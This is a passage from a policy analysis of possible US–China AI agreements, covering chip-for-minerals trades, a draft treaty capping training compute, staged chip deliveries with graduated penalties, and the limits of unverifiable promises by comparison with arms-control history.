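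The American lead in models would stay outside such a deal, since Beijing has no good way to verify a limit on unreleased American models. This may benefit Washington less than it first appears, because chips help companies build models, so selling them could shrink the lead. Fudan University describes a May 2026 warning from Anthropic that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to a few months by copying model outputs, renting compute abroad and exploiting loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in stricter controls.

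Electricity, China's most visible AI advantage, is harder to trade because China cannot send it across the Pacific. Grid equipment and rare earths are easier to deliver. If bargains lean toward hardware, the two countries might therefore trade chips for minerals in deals that have little to do with AI safety.

Washington might instead gain more. Egel and Vaynman argue that a country with an advantage can use arms control to preserve it, and that the weaker side may accept if it expects to do worse without a deal. A freeze on total compute would preserve a large American lead. Rhodium Group expects strict export controls to widen that lead, so Beijing might still consider a freeze. Under a freeze, Washington would have to monitor chips made in China, which outsiders can count only roughly.

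Beijing can also decline what Washington offers, as it showed by discouraging purchases of the H20 chip, so an asset that is easy to count is useful in a deal only if the other side wants it.

ORF Middle East's account of one Trump–Xi meeting offers some evidence that bargains lean toward hardware. It reports that business on chips, tariffs and rare earths moved forward, while the two sides postponed or left out training data, open-weight models and rules for frontier AI. However, the published summit terms did not include chip sales.

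### Using hardware limits to restrain models

Governments that cannot verify a limit on models could limit the hardware needed to train them. The most detailed version of this idea is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of very powerful AI. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

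Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. The rule would leave a wide margin of safety, but satellites could not enforce it, because the smallest sites they reliably find are about 600 times larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Sixteen H100s use less than 0.02 megawatts. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory and rely on declarations and informants.

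Hardware limits also weaken as training methods become more efficient. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research, and enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Their plan starts with chips because chips can be counted, but it also depends on a commitment about what researchers do, which is among the hardest to verify. They acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI.

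A less ambitious agreement could use compute only as a warning sign. Daley proposes that each country declare large training runs in advance. Neither would have to stop training, but both would have less reason to fear a surprise. A declaration would be a poor guide to how capable the finished model was, so testing would still matter.

### Delivering in stages and leaving advantages out

Negotiators can reduce the damage from cheating by dividing an exchange into small steps. If the United States shipped a million H100-equivalents in ten equal batches, each after a delivery of Chinese grid equipment, it could lose at most one batch before noticing that China had stopped delivering.

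Shipping chips in stages helps less when China promises to refrain from something, because a secret project that escapes the first check will often escape the next for the same reason. If monitors had a 30 percent chance of catching a forbidden model before each of ten batches, they would have a 97 percent chance of catching it at least once, but only if the checks were independent. Washington also could not take back the chips it had already shipped.

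The penalty can also come in stages. Egel and Vaynman point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which let the other parties restore sanctions over a violation without leaving the agreement. Iran could then win relief by complying again. Washington could suspend chip licenses for a few months instead of ending the deal, and might then be more willing to act on an uncertain finding.

A deal could also leave one side's advantage unrestricted, as SALT I did with American warheads. Washington might accept chip terms that favor China because the deal didn't restrict American models. But the American lead in models is a matter of months and could disappear while the concession on chips remained.

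### Promises without verification

Some promises may be worth making even if nobody can check them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, governments restrict behavior instead of possession. For example, the two countries could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. Victims would be more likely to detect an attack than to find the model behind it, but only after the damage had begun.

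The Biological Weapons Convention is the main warning against banning possession without verification. It is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and they consider its verification problems severe. Biotechnology companies use much of the same equipment as a weapons program, and inspectors could learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Countries later tried to negotiate a way to check compliance, but Daley notes that they also disagreed about commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

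The United States could see the Krasnoyarsk radar and keep pressing Moscow about it, and the two sides resolved their disputes over Soviet treaty violations in 1989. Outsiders had much less evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program, which was hidden inside laboratories.

A promise not to train a certain model resembles the biological weapons case more than the radar case. The training can take place in a building that also serves ordinary customers, and a government can deny that the model exists. The summit promise on human control of military AI has a similar weakness. Washington could accept such promises if it would lose little by being deceived, as when it gave up biological weapons it had already decided not to keep. It would risk much more if it stopped developing its own best models in return.
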